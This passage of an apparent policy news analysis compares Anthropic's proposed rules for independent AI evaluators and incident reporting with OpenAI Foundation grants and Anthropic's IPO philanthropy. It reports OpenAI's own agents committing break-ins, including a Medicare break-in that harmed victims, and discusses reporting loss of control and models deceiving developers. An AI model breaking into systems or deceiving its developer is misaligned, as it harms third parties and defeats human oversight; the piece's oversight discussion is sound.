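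Anthropic's framework sets a stricter standard for people who evaluate AI models. They must have no financial interest in the developer, and must disclose their funding, shares and board positions. Anthropic suggests paying them from a common fund so that no single company supports them. The OpenAI Foundation could not evaluate OpenAI's models under this standard, and does not offer to. But Zaremba wants to support independent institutions that evaluate model safety, and an evaluator that relied on the foundation's grants would depend indirectly on OpenAI's financial success. Routing the money through a body like AISI, as the Alignment Project does, would largely solve this.

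Some proposals in Anthropic's framework would constrain the company, including penalties that rise with worldwide revenue and outside reviews that it could not censor. Others would help its business, such as government assistance in releasing hacking tools to defenders and a system for reporting rivals who train their models on its output.

It also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Developers would have 15 days to report a loss of control, but only if it caused death or bodily injury. Other categories cover stolen models, catastrophic harm, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. The Medicare break-in would probably not have qualified. Anthropic wrote the definition before anyone outside OpenAI knew of that break-in, so there is no reason to suspect that it had such cases in mind. But a government that copied the definition would leave out the kind of incident that Australia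 wants companies to report.

Grants are also a small part of how these companies affect society's resilience. Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofits at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that whether the product serves humanity matters as much as whether the wealth goes to charity. OpenAI's search for break-ins by its own agents costs more than $500,000 a day, a rate that would use up the foundation's $130 million within 260 days. More careful testing might have avoided some of that cost and spared the agents' victims.

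Much more money may follow from Anthropic, which listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. Its founders have pledged 80% of their holdings, about $112 billion. Donors who keep the shares will have the same conflict as the OpenAI Foundation, but they could reduce it by selling and investing elsewhere. Resilience will also compete with causes such as global health and animal welfare. At least one founder plans to donate within weeks, but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, about when a four-month adaptation buffer that began in December would end.
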